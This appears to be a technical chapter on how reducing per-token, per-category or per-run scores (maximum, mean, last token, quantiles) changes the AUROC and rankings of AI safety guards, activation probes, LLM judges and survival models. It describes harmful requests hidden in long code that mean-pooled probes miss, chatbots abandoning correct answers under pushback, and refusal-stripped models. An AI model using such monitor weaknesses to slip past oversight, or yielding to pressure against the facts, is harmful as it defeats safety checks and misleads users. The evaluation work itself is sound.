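| Patient | Possible years of death |
|---|---|
| Finn | 2, 4 or 9 |
| Gail | 1, 6 or 8 |
| Hugo | 3, 5 or 7 |

Gail dies before Finn, Hugo before Gail, and Finn before Hugo, each with probability 5/9. Any ranking of the three must therefore put at least one pair in the less likely order. More generally, an optimal score always exists for two classes but isn't guaranteed to exist for several ordered levels (*Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions*, 2018). Gandy and Matcham avoid the problem by letting the score change over time.

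### Harm categories

Suppose a guard gives two prompts the following probabilities.

| Prompt | Violence | Self-harm | Maximum | Any violation, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Scoring each item by its maximum probability ranks Y above X. But if the label is "any violation" and the two kinds of harm are independent, X should rank higher, because its probability of violation is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.60 for Y. Only X is a violation with probability 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, and only Y with probability 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, so when exactly one of them is a violation, the maximum ranks the pair wrongly twice as often as correctly.

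However, the harms may not be independent. If violence and self-harm always occurred together in prompts like X, the probability of any violation would be only 0.50, and the maximum would be correct. If they never occurred together, it would be 1. In general, the probability of any violation is at least the largest category probability and at most the sum of the category probabilities. X should rank above Y unless the probability of both harms occurring together is more than 0.4, which can't be determined from the category probabilities alone.

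The independence formula can also mislead when a guard has many overlapping categories. Eleven categories at 0.05 each give a combined probability of 0.43, even if the same rude phrase produced all eleven scores. The maximum would be 0.05. When the overlap is unknown, the maximum is a defensible cautious choice, though a guard that predicts "any violation" directly removes the need to combine categories.

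In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) had to choose how to reduce several probabilities to one score when they compared Meta's first Llama Guard with older moderation services. OpenAI's service gave probabilities for eleven categories, and Perspective, a Google service for moderating comments, gave them for six, including insults and profanity. The researchers took the maximum over all of a service's categories, whether or not a category matched the test set's policy. For Llama Guard, they used the probability of its first token. The table gives the AUPRC for prompts.

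| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The results all use the maximum, so they don't show how much another reduction would have changed the two services' scores. On Meta's own test set, a better reduction would probably not have closed the gap of 0.18 between Llama Guard and OpenAI's service. Meta had trained Llama Guard on examples from the same collection, with the same categories. OpenAI's service had no category for weapons or drugs, and no reduction can recover a kind of harm that a model doesn't predict. For weapons prompts alone, Llama Guard scored 0.798 and OpenAI's service 0.035. On OpenAI's test set, the gap was only 0.009, so the choice of reduction could have mattered.

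Inan and colleagues treated the systems differently in other ways too, not all of which favored Llama Guard. They could describe each test set's categories in Llama Guard's prompt, which the fixed services didn't allow. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised its score on OpenAI's test set to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's own service. But when they scored one category at a time, Llama Guard had to distinguish that category from all other texts, including those with other kinds of harm. The services only had to distinguish it from benign texts, which is easier, and the researchers warned that this could produce optimistic results. Microsoft's Azure service returned a severity from 0 to 6 for each category. The researchers used the highest severity and chose the threshold for each dataset that gave Azure the best average precision.

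Such choices can carry over into later papers. *AEGIS* (2024), which introduced another set of safety classifiers, copied the Perspective figures of 0.787 and 0.532 from the Llama Guard paper, so its comparison also relies on taking the maximum. It reran Llama Guard and got 0.664 on ToxicChat instead of 0.626. The 0.038 difference equals Llama Guard's original lead over OpenAI's service on ToxicChat, so a lead this small could depend on implementation details.

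### Severity grades

Some guards grade severity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a guard uses levels 0 to 3 and predicts the following for two texts.

| Text | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Expected level | Level 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| V | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

U is either harmless or extremely harmful, while V is almost certainly somewhat harmful. U should rank higher if the label is "level 3", because its probability of level 3 is 0.45 and V's is 0, but V should rank higher if the label is "level 2 or above". Ranking by expected level also puts V higher, so in a test of level-3 detection it would order the pair wrongly whenever U was positive.

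The expected level is the probability of level 1 or above, plus that of level 2 or above, plus that of level 3. Like the restricted mean survival time, which adds up survival probabilities in the same way, it combines the probabilities of several events. It also treats the steps between levels as equal. If an operator thought level 3 serious enough to count as 5, U's expected score would rise to 2.25 and exceed V's 1.80. Ranking by expected harm makes sense when the numbers assigned to the levels measure harm, but then AUROC for a single cut-off is a poor test of the ranking.

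An evaluator could instead use the C-index to check whether texts with higher true grades get higher scores. This has the same problem as in survival analysis, because the comparison that decides which text should score higher differs from pair to pair. V would have the higher grade in 55% of pairs like U and V, even though U is much more likely to reach level 3.

### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. If an evaluator had the probabilities of the three labels, the strict score would be P(controversial) + P(unsafe) and the loose score would be P(unsafe). A text with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, in that order, would score 0.9 in strict mode and 0.1 in loose mode. A text with probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5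 would score 0.5 in both modes, so it would rank below the first text in strict mode and above it in loose mode.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) evaluates verdicts rather than probabilities, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Qwen team calculated each Qwen3Guard average by taking the better of its two modes on each benchmark, as they state below their tables. Rival guards had only one mode each. The next table recalculates the averages over the seven English prompt benchmarks with the mode held fixed.

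| Qwen3Guard model | Strict throughout | Loose throughout | Better mode on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| 0.6B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |

PolyGuard had the highest average of the other models, at 87.0, and WildGuard averaged 85.8. Both Qwen3Guard models average higher than PolyGuard when the mode is chosen separately for each benchmark. If one mode is used for all benchmarks, whichever mode that is, both average lower than PolyGuard, and the smaller one also averages lower than WildGuard.

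The Qwen team's own test of the third label supports the same conclusion. They trained the 4B model with and without the label, and it raised the average score only when the better mode was chosen separately for each benchmark. From their figures, the average over the same benchmarks was 85.8 without the label. With it, the average was 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode on each benchmark.

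There is a good argument for allowing some choice of mode, because benchmarks disagree about borderline content. The Aegis benchmark is strict and OpenAI's is more permissive. A company with a permissive policy would use loose mode, and under the event-probability rule it should, because its policy defines "harmful" as a different event. A fair test would choose the mode from each benchmark's written policy before looking at the results. The Qwen team instead chose whichever mode had the higher F1 on the test set, which also rewards differences due to chance. The team could have given rivals that output probabilities the same freedom by scoring each at the better of two thresholds.

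The choice of mode changed which model ranked first in some tests but not others. On English responses, the 8B model averaged 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both above the best rival, WildGuard, at 79.9. On a set of prompts in 40 languages, the 8B model scored 85.0 in strict mode but about 49 in loose mode, while PolyGuard scored 80.9. Strict mode was better for every language in that set, so the published average used strict mode throughout.

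These changes in F1 don't imply equal changes in AUROC. An evaluator who has only the verdicts can treat the three labels as an ordered scale, with the two modes as two thresholds on it. AUROC would use both thresholds, with half credit for ties, so the evaluator wouldn't need to choose a mode.

### A score for every token

An activation probe, which reads a language model's internal activity, can score every token in a text. Which text ranks highest can depend on whether texts are ranked by their maximum score, their mean score or the score of their last token.

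| Text | Token scores | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside a harmless document | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Conversation that gradually turns harmful | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Borderline throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The maximum penalises long texts because each token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token of a benign text has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

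1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so the real increase would be slower.

Scoring a text by its highest token score can distort AUROC badly when harmful and benign texts differ in length. For example, a useless probe might give every token a random score. If the harmful texts have 1,000 tokens and the benign ones 100, the highest of the 1,100 scores in a pair is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the harmful text with probability 1,000/1,100. The probe would have an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.09 if the lengths were swapped. Using the mean instead would give 0.5 in both cases if the random scores were uniform.

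The mean has the opposite weakness, since a short harmful passage hardly affects the average of a long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems. The researchers trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts in most cases, and then tested them on short and very long ones. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by inserting a harmful request at the start, at the end or near the end of a large body of code.

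| Probe and how it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention probe, best short window | 5.2% | 1.0% | 2.74% |
| Rolling attention probe, maximum | 0.0% | 6.5% | 4.50% |

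An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling version calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Both rows for the rolling probe are for a version that combines the outputs from 20 sets of weights. The overall test error also covers short prompts and conversations, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

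The errors on long prompts partly reflect the threshold, because Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on short prompts. One operating point only loosely constrains the ROC curve. On the long prompts, the attention probe with the maximum had a 44% false-positive rate and a 100% true-positive rate, which is compatible with any AUROC from 0.56 to 1. A higher threshold might have separated long attacks from long benign prompts well. But length would lower AUROC on a benchmark that mixed long and short prompts, because the metric would then also include comparisons of long benign prompts with short attacks.

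Another remedy was to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts, but training required 22 times the resources.

### Choosing how to combine the tokens

The event-probability rule helps only if the meaning of the token scores is clear. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic trained probes to predict from each token whether the whole exchange was harmful. The last token's score is based on the most information about that event, because that token comes after all the others. Suppose instead that each score is the probability that harm starts at that token, given that it hasn't started before. The probability that the text contains harm is then 1 − Π(1 − pₜ), where the product is the survival probability, or the probability that harm never starts. With the same score at every token, a longer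 text would correctly get a higher risk.

The best choice can depend on how the classifier is deployed. If an operator stops a response as soon as any token's score crosses a threshold, the stopped responses are exactly those whose maximum score crosses it, so an AUROC based on the last token would measure a different system. Anthropic reduced the effect of isolated spikes by averaging scores over a sliding window during training and, in operation, using an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. If token errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate in the 1,000-token example from 63% to about 0.1%, but real errors tend to cluster.

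The best way to combine token scores varies between experiments. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and tested them on six other datasets. The mean, attention and "softmax" probes, which all use every token, did best. The softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. Probes that used the maximum score came close to the best results only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have revealed the answer.

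In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), by contrast, the last token's score had a higher AUROC than the maximum in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 when the task was to recognise true statements. For sentiment, the mean's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.015 higher than the last token's, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The paper notes that its probes were fitted at the last token, so the poor results for the maximum show that such a probe doesn't transfer well to other tokens. A probe designed for the maximum might do better.

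The maximum did well in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), which looked for security flaws in code. For each language model, the researchers tried the mean, the last token, the maximum and the maximum of a sliding window, and kept the one with the highest cross-validated AUROC. Every selected probe used one of the two maximums. This is plausible because a few tokens can contain the whole flaw, whereas the seriousness of a conversation may depend on context throughout.

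A single alarming word can also cause a false positive. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified a discussion of game strategy as harmful intent because they reacted to keywords. Even attention probes can make this mistake. One trained by McKenzie and colleagues classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they removed the word "emergency".

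The choice of reduction sometimes makes little difference. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether a model's answers are correct, and taking the mean over tokens gave an AUROC within about 0.02 of taking the maximum. The researchers trained the probe after combining the tokens, so it could adapt to either choice.

### Repeated samples and ensembles

An evaluator can also run a classifier several times, or train several versions of it, and get several probabilities for the same prompt. Suppose prompt G gets 0.4 in all ten runs, while prompt H gets 0.1 in eight runs and 0.9 in two. The mean is 0.40 for G and 0.26 for H, but the 90th percentile is 0.4 for G and 0.9 for H.

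If exactly one of the ten runs gives the true probability, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of the event is the mean. The upper quantile is more pessimistic and indicates how high the risk might be if the runs with the highest predictions were right. An operator might prefer it because an attack that fools most versions of a classifier may not fool all of them. Validation data can test whether errors arise this way.

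The relevant event can also depend on the setting. Suppose the ten numbers are the chances that each of ten chatbot answers is harmful. The mean is still the right score for the risk that a randomly chosen answer is harmful, and G has the higher mean. But if the answers are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten is harmful is 0.994 for G and 0.996 for H, so H has a slightly higher risk of producing any harmful answer.

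Averaging several scores for each case can produce a different ranking depending on whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds. Suppose both members of a pair of classifiers give one prompt 0.45, and they give another prompt 0.01 and 0.95. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.48, so the second prompt ranks higher. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.45 and about 0.30, so the first ranks higher. The two scales always give the same ranking when each case has only one score, or when the maximum is used instead of the average. The linear probe in the Gemini experiments averages its raw token scores before converting them to a probability.

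Researchers often use a plain average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained each attention probe from three random starting points and averaged the scores. McKenzie and colleagues combined a low-compute probe with a larger language model. They sent only the uncertain cases to the larger model, averaged the two scores for those cases, and kept the probe's score for the rest. They also tried taking the higher score and replacing the probe's score with the larger model's, but found averaging the most consistent. If the larger model tends to give higher probabilities than the probe, averaging moves the uncertain cases up the ranking simply because the larger model also scored them.

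The Qwen team used a much stricter rule to create training labels for streaming. They had several language models continue a response from each token, and labeled the token unsafe only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge model agreed. A few such continuations were therefore not enough to make the label unsafe, although they would have raised an upper quantile. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot.

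### When the combination decides which detector wins

None of these papers reports that a different classifier had the highest AUROC when several reductions were applied to the same outputs, so none directly parallels DeepHit's fall from first to last. But figures from two of the probe papers imply that a detector can overtake a rival, or fall behind it, depending on how it combines tokens.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) give the clearest AUROC example in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* They built a probe to detect violations of written rules, such as data protection law, and compared it with guards on cases from 20 areas of regulation. Their main results use the last token. They also tested the mean and the maximum, but not in the comparison with the guards. The next table shows both sets of results.

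| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.952 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 |
| Prompted language model | 0.901 |
| Probe, maximum | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 |
| Probe, mean | 0.853 |

The probe ranks first when scored by the last token, but it falls behind Qwen3Guard and the prompted model when scored by the maximum, and behind WildGuard as well when scored by the mean. The drop may not be due to the reduction alone, because the reading position can also affect how the probe is fitted. The last token isn't a safe choice in general either, since the probe's AUROC fell to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case.

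Sadhu and colleagues also found an unfair comparison in their earlier draft. A guard can read a case as a user's prompt or as a chatbot's response, and the draft used the weaker option for three of the guards. This lowered WildGuard's AUROC by 0.090, Llama Guard 3's by 0.060 and Qwen3Guard's by 0.023. The final version uses the stronger option for every guard. The probe still has an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from the same areas of regulation and the guards were not, so the researchers base their main claim on a separate test with unfamiliar data.

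The other example is the rolling attention probe in the Gemini experiments. Its overall test error was 2.74% with the best short window and 4.50% with the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to do the same job, had an error of 3.71%, so the probe had the lower error only with the best short window. This change in ranking is for error at a chosen threshold, not AUROC. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, so the two results may come from different trained probes. A version with ten sets of weights beat Flash Lite either way, with errors of 2.64% and 2.50%.

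In survival analysis, the evaluator often reduces a finished model's curve to a score. With probes, the developer usually chooses the combination while building the model, and trying several on validation data is ordinary model selection. Comparisons with rival methods become unfair if the developer chooses on the test data or tunes the rivals much less. The code-security paper searched over layers, ways of combining tokens and training settings for its probes, then compared their accuracy with that of yes-or-no answers from the same language model, which were near chance. The gap of 21 to 28 percentage points is probably too large for the search to explain, but the comparison is between a tuned detector and a hard label.

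McKenzie and colleagues did more to get good results from both their probes and the language models they compared them with. They tried several prompts for the language models and converted each model's preference between two possible answers into a probability. They chose the attention probe as their main probe because it had the highest average AUROC on development data, and kept it even though the softmax probe scored slightly higher on the test sets.

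## Comparing AI models by judge scores and by time to failure

Researchers often compare AI models by having another language model grade their responses, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. Before this judge prints a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives a predicted distribution over the nine grades. The printed grade is usually the mode, the grade with the highest probability. An evaluator can instead use the mean, the median, or a low quantile such as the 1st percentile, which is a bad grade whenever the judge assigns bad grades a total probability of at least 1%.

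These reductions can rank the same responses differently. In this invented example, the risk-averse mean is the mean grade minus a penalty for the spread of grades below it.

| Response | Predicted grades | Mode | Mean | 1st percentile | Risk-averse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (60%), 2 (40%) | 8 | 5.6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| B | 7 (90%), 6 (10%) | 7 | 6.9 | 6 | 6.6 |
| C | 9 (97%), 1 (3%) | 9 | 8.8 | 1 | 7.4 |

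A higher grade means a better response, whereas a higher risk score means greater risk. The mode ranks C first and B last. The mean also ranks C first, but ranks A last. The 1st percentile ranks B first and C last.

The best choice depends on what the score is for. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) shows that if the judge's distribution is calibrated, the mean has the lowest expected squared error and the mode is the most likely to match the true grade exactly. Neither is always best for predicting which of two responses people will prefer. If the grades of A and B were independent draws from the distributions above, A would get the higher grade 60% of the time, even though B has the higher mean. As with predicting which of two deaths comes first, there may be no single score per response that orders every pair well.

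### Four judges and two ways of scoring them

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested these reductions on four judges from 2024: GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B). Prometheus-2-7B's developers trained it specifically for judging. The judges gave scores from 1 to 9.

The test data were pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs in four categories, which are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. MT-Bench has 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. A judge earned one point for giving the better response the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. This accuracy is a concordance measure like AUROC with half credit for ties, except that it compares only responses to the same prompt.

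The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The cases cover every judge, the four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench, three ways of asking for a judgment, and prompts with and without written reasoning before the grade. The next table gives the judges' accuracy, in percent, when they graded each response separately without written reasoning. The RewardBench figures are averages over the four categories.

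| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |

On RewardBench, Llama leads Prometheus by 72.2 to 66.0 with the mode and by 79.3 to 75.2 with the mean. But Prometheus scored by its mean beats Llama scored by its mode, 75.2 to 72.2. On MT-Bench, scoring Llama by its mean and GPT-4o by its mode would put Llama ahead, 81.5 to 80.5, although GPT-4o leads when both are scored the same way. An evaluator could easily make this mistake because anyone who runs an open model can read all its grade probabilities, while a commercial provider may return only text or, as OpenAI did in this study, the probabilities of the top 20 tokens.

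Comparisons are much more stable when both judges are scored the same way. Switching every judge from the mode to the mean never reverses the order of two judges on MT-Bench or on the RewardBench average, for any of the three ways of asking, with or without reasoning. The order does sometimes reverse within a single category. In the chat category, again with separate grades and no reasoning, GPT-4o leads Llama by 89.7 to 87.6 with the mode but trails by 94.3 to 95.8 with the mean. Llama's lead with the mean amounts to about five of the category's 358 pairs.

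### Mostly a matter of ties

The mean is more accurate than the mode almost entirely because it breaks ties. With the mode, Llama gave both responses the same grade in 35% of RewardBench pairs. The mean was 69% accurate on those pairs, whereas a tie counts as 50%. That 19-point gain on 35% of the pairs should raise overall accuracy by about 6.7 points, and the actual rise was 7.1. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were tied and the mean was 72% accurate on them, so the same calculation gives 3.7 points, and the actual rise was 4.0. On the remaining pairs, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate.

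This is the same problem as with coarse probabilities from a classifier. DeepHit's two scores ordered many patients differently, whereas a judge's mode and mean usually give the same order when the modes aren't tied. Pairs like A and B must therefore be rare in these benchmarks or roughly cancel out. Wang and colleagues also compared the two distributions directly, by the probability that one response would get the higher grade. This method would favour A over B, but it was no more accurate than the mean, at 78.9% against 79.3% for Llama and 87.8% against 88.0% for GPT-4o.

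Asking judges for grades from 1 to 99 to avoid ties helped the median but not the mode. With Llama, the median's tie rate fell from 29% to 11% and its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.5%. With GPT-4o, the mode's tie rate rose slightly, from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Judges give round numbers more probability, so many responses share the same most likely grade even when 99 grades are available. When GPT-4o reasoned first on MT-Bench, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring number only 0.002.

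Written reasoning also narrows the judge's score distribution, which changes the comparison. After giving reasons for a score of 7, a judge puts most of its probability on 7, so the mean is close to the mode. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for the mean and from 72.2% to 69.6% for the mode. An evaluator who lets only one of two judges reason would change both that judge's judgment and how much information remains in its distribution. The study used only one reasoning prompt per setting and no models trained to reason at length, so its advice to leave out reasoning may not apply to newer judges.

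Giving more weight to low grades helped slightly. On RewardBench, Llama's accuracy was 76.0% with the 1st percentile and 73.6% with the median, and the risk-averse mean reached 79.9%, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary mean. For GPT-4o, the 1st percentile was slightly worse than the median (84.3% compared with 84.6%). A small probability of a very low grade may sometimes mean that the judge has partly detected an error. These gains are much smaller than those from breaking ties.

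### What a single grade leaves out

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied contradictions within a single judge. The judge graded responses separately and also chose between them directly, and a conflict was a pair where the two results disagreed. With integer grades from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B had a conflict in 23.32% of pairs. Using a finer scale and taking the expected grade reduced this to 14.89%. An older method that also weights grades by their probabilities, but doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1, reached 15.77%, so most of the improvement came from using probabilities.

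The scores improved less than the fall in conflicts suggests. Two equal grades count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. The team's check against human-verified grades is more informative. For the same judge on the 100-point scale, the team's score was closer to the verified grade than the ordinary grade was in 54.53% of cases, a modest gain.

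Two different distributions can have the same integer grade but different means. The mean also loses information. A response that is certain to get a 5 has the same mean as one equally likely to get a 1 or a 9, but an operator worried about rare disasters would want to tell them apart.

Comparing responses directly avoids reducing predicted distributions to scores, as Antolini's index does, but it may not produce a consistent ranking. A judge can prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. It can also rate A equal to B and B equal to C, yet prefer A to C. Llama-3.1-70B was inconsistent in one of these ways in 15.22% of groups of five responses. Adding up its probabilities for both orders of presentation, instead of declaring a tie when the two orders disagreed, cut this to 4.40%.

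Liu and colleagues found that the grading scale also matters. They compared scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale agreed best with human grades in at least one combination. An evaluator therefore has considerable freedom in choosing a scale. In a held-out test on 24 combinations, choosing the scoring method on validation data gave an average rank correlation with human grades of 0.187, compared with the 0.257 that would have resulted from choosing the best method after seeing the test results.

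The paper's own system, JudgeMoE, combines six small judges and learns how much weight to give each one for a particular response. It merges the judges' whole distributions before taking the mean. The order matters because JudgeMoE uses a weighted geometric average, which favours grades to which all the judges assign a reasonable probability. With an ordinary weighted average of the distributions, averaging the judges' means would give the same result.

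To see how much the distributions contribute, the researchers varied what the system could use. Its average correlation with human grades was 0.263 with only the printed grades, 0.310 with only the mean grades, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries, such as the judge's confidence, raised it to 0.378, though this increase could be due to chance. They recommend that every benchmark report state the grading scale, how the evaluator extracted the score, and whether expected scores came from token probabilities or from printed grades.

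### Safety scores without labelled answers

All these studies had human grades or preferences to check the judges against. A public agency choosing a chatbot for its own language and laws may have none. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, developed a tool for this situation, called SimpleAudit, and tested it in Norwegian. One language model, the auditor, questions the model under test over several turns. Another, the judge, then grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for the safest result. The model's score is its average grade over all N scenarios, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

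Score = 100/(4N) · Σ sᵢ

This score is also a reduction, but of a tally of results rather than a prediction. A model that gets grade 2 in every scenario scores 50, as does a model that gets grade 4 in half the scenarios and fails critically in the rest. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of critical failures separately.

The evaluation had no labelled answers, so it checked whether the score responds to safety by comparing safe models with "abliterated" copies, which lack the internal mechanism for refusing requests. The safe models came in three sizes, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each model and each copy ran ten times. AUROC here is the probability that a random run of a safe model scores higher than a random run of its abliterated copy, so each value is based on 100 pairs of runs.

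With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. The 0.98 is due to one low-scoring run of a safe model. Across all twelve combinations of size, judge and auditor that the paper treats as reliable, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The lowest value had a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.00, so ten runs per model leave considerable uncertainty.

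They calculated AUROC separately for each model size because size can also affect the score. Suppose a small safe model scores 40 and its stripped copy 20, while a large safe model scores 80 and its stripped copy 50. Within each size, the safe model scores higher, so AUROC is 1. If an evaluator pools the sizes, the small safe model scores below the large stripped one, and AUROC falls to 0.75 even though the tool scored each safe model above its stripped copy.

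Pooling models of different sizes can also make a useless score look accurate. A score that depends only on size, and is higher for larger models, would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each size. But if nine out of ten safe runs and only one out of ten stripped runs came from large models, its pooled AUROC would be 0.90. Gautam and colleagues used equal numbers of runs, which would prevent this second error but not the first.

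Gautam and colleagues also warn against choosing an auditor by AUROC. When they replaced a 35-billion-parameter auditor with a 122-billion-parameter one and kept the smaller judge, AUROC fell for all three model sizes, most of all for the 9-billion-parameter models, where it dropped from 0.995 to 0.905. The stronger auditor made the safe models fail more often, while the stripped models were already near the bottom of the scale. A lower AUROC can therefore result from harder questioning, but it still reflects a real loss in the ability to compare models. They recommend matching the auditor's ability to the models under test, since a very strong auditor makes all the safe models look alike.

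The high AUROC values show that the tool can detect the removal of refusal training, which is a large change, but they are weaker evidence that it can order two ordinary models correctly. In a trial comparison on 36 Norwegian scenarios, the largest Borealis model scored 6.0 points above Google's Gemma 3 of the same size and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). On the scenarios about language, however, the scores were nearly level and Borealis's rate of critical failures was 3.8 points higher. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on the category and measure chosen.

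The same validation method leaves users even more choice with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, because Petri grades conversations on 38 dimensions. One of them, "concerning", separated safe from stripped models with an AUROC above 0.99. Gautam and colleagues were only checking whether any dimension would pass, and some failed. Anyone who uses Petri to compare models should therefore decide which dimensions to use and how to combine them before looking at the results.

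### Predicting when a chatbot will give in

The C-index itself appears in research on how long a chatbot keeps to a correct answer under pressure. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) analysed 36,951 conversation turns with nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly and continued with up to eight hostile follow-ups, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event was the first wrong answer, and a conversation was censored if the model stayed correct for all eight turns.

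The study uses the C-index to compare nine survival models, not to rank the nine language models. The survival models use features such as the subject, the language model's identity and the drift in meaning between prompts to predict how soon each conversation will go wrong. They include two Cox models, a random survival forest and six accelerated failure time (AFT) models, which assume that a feature stretches or shrinks the time to failure by a constant factor. The integrated Brier score averages the Brier score over the eight turns, and lower is better.

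| Survival model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox (two versions) | 0.861–0.868 | 0.343–0.344 |
| AFT (six versions) | 0.869–0.874 | 0.175–0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

Li and colleagues specify Harrell's index, which needs one risk score per conversation. They don't state in the paper or its appendices how they got that score from each model's predictions.

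The omission doesn't matter for the AFT models. Each predicts curves of the form S(t) = G((ln t − μ)/σ), where G is a decreasing function and σ is the same for every conversation. A higher μ therefore means a higher survival probability at every turn, so the curves never cross and all the usual reductions give the same order.

The forest ranks last, with a C-index 0.029 below that of the best AFT models. This could be due to how its predicted survival curves were reduced to scores. The curves can cross, so the forest's C-index may depend on the choice of reduction. On the rat data, that choice changed a forest's C-index by much more than 0.029.

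A Cox model normally ranks conversations by risk in the same order at every turn, but these Cox models use features that change from turn to turn. A conversation's predicted risk can rise after an abrupt prompt and fall again later. Harrell's index is calculated from one score per conversation, so someone has to choose a turn or combine the turns, and that choice could change the ranking.

The choice could also leak the outcome into the score. One feature, cumulative drift, adds up the changes in meaning so far, so it can only grow as a conversation continues. In both the Cox and AFT models, higher cumulative drift is associated with lower risk. If the risk score used the features from a conversation's last recorded turn, longer conversations would tend to get lower risk scores partly because they had lasted longer. The same could happen in the AFT models, which use summaries of each conversation,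 if those summaries stopped at the first wrong answer. Summarizing all eight planned prompts would avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues don't state which turns the summaries cover.

### When hazards aren't proportional

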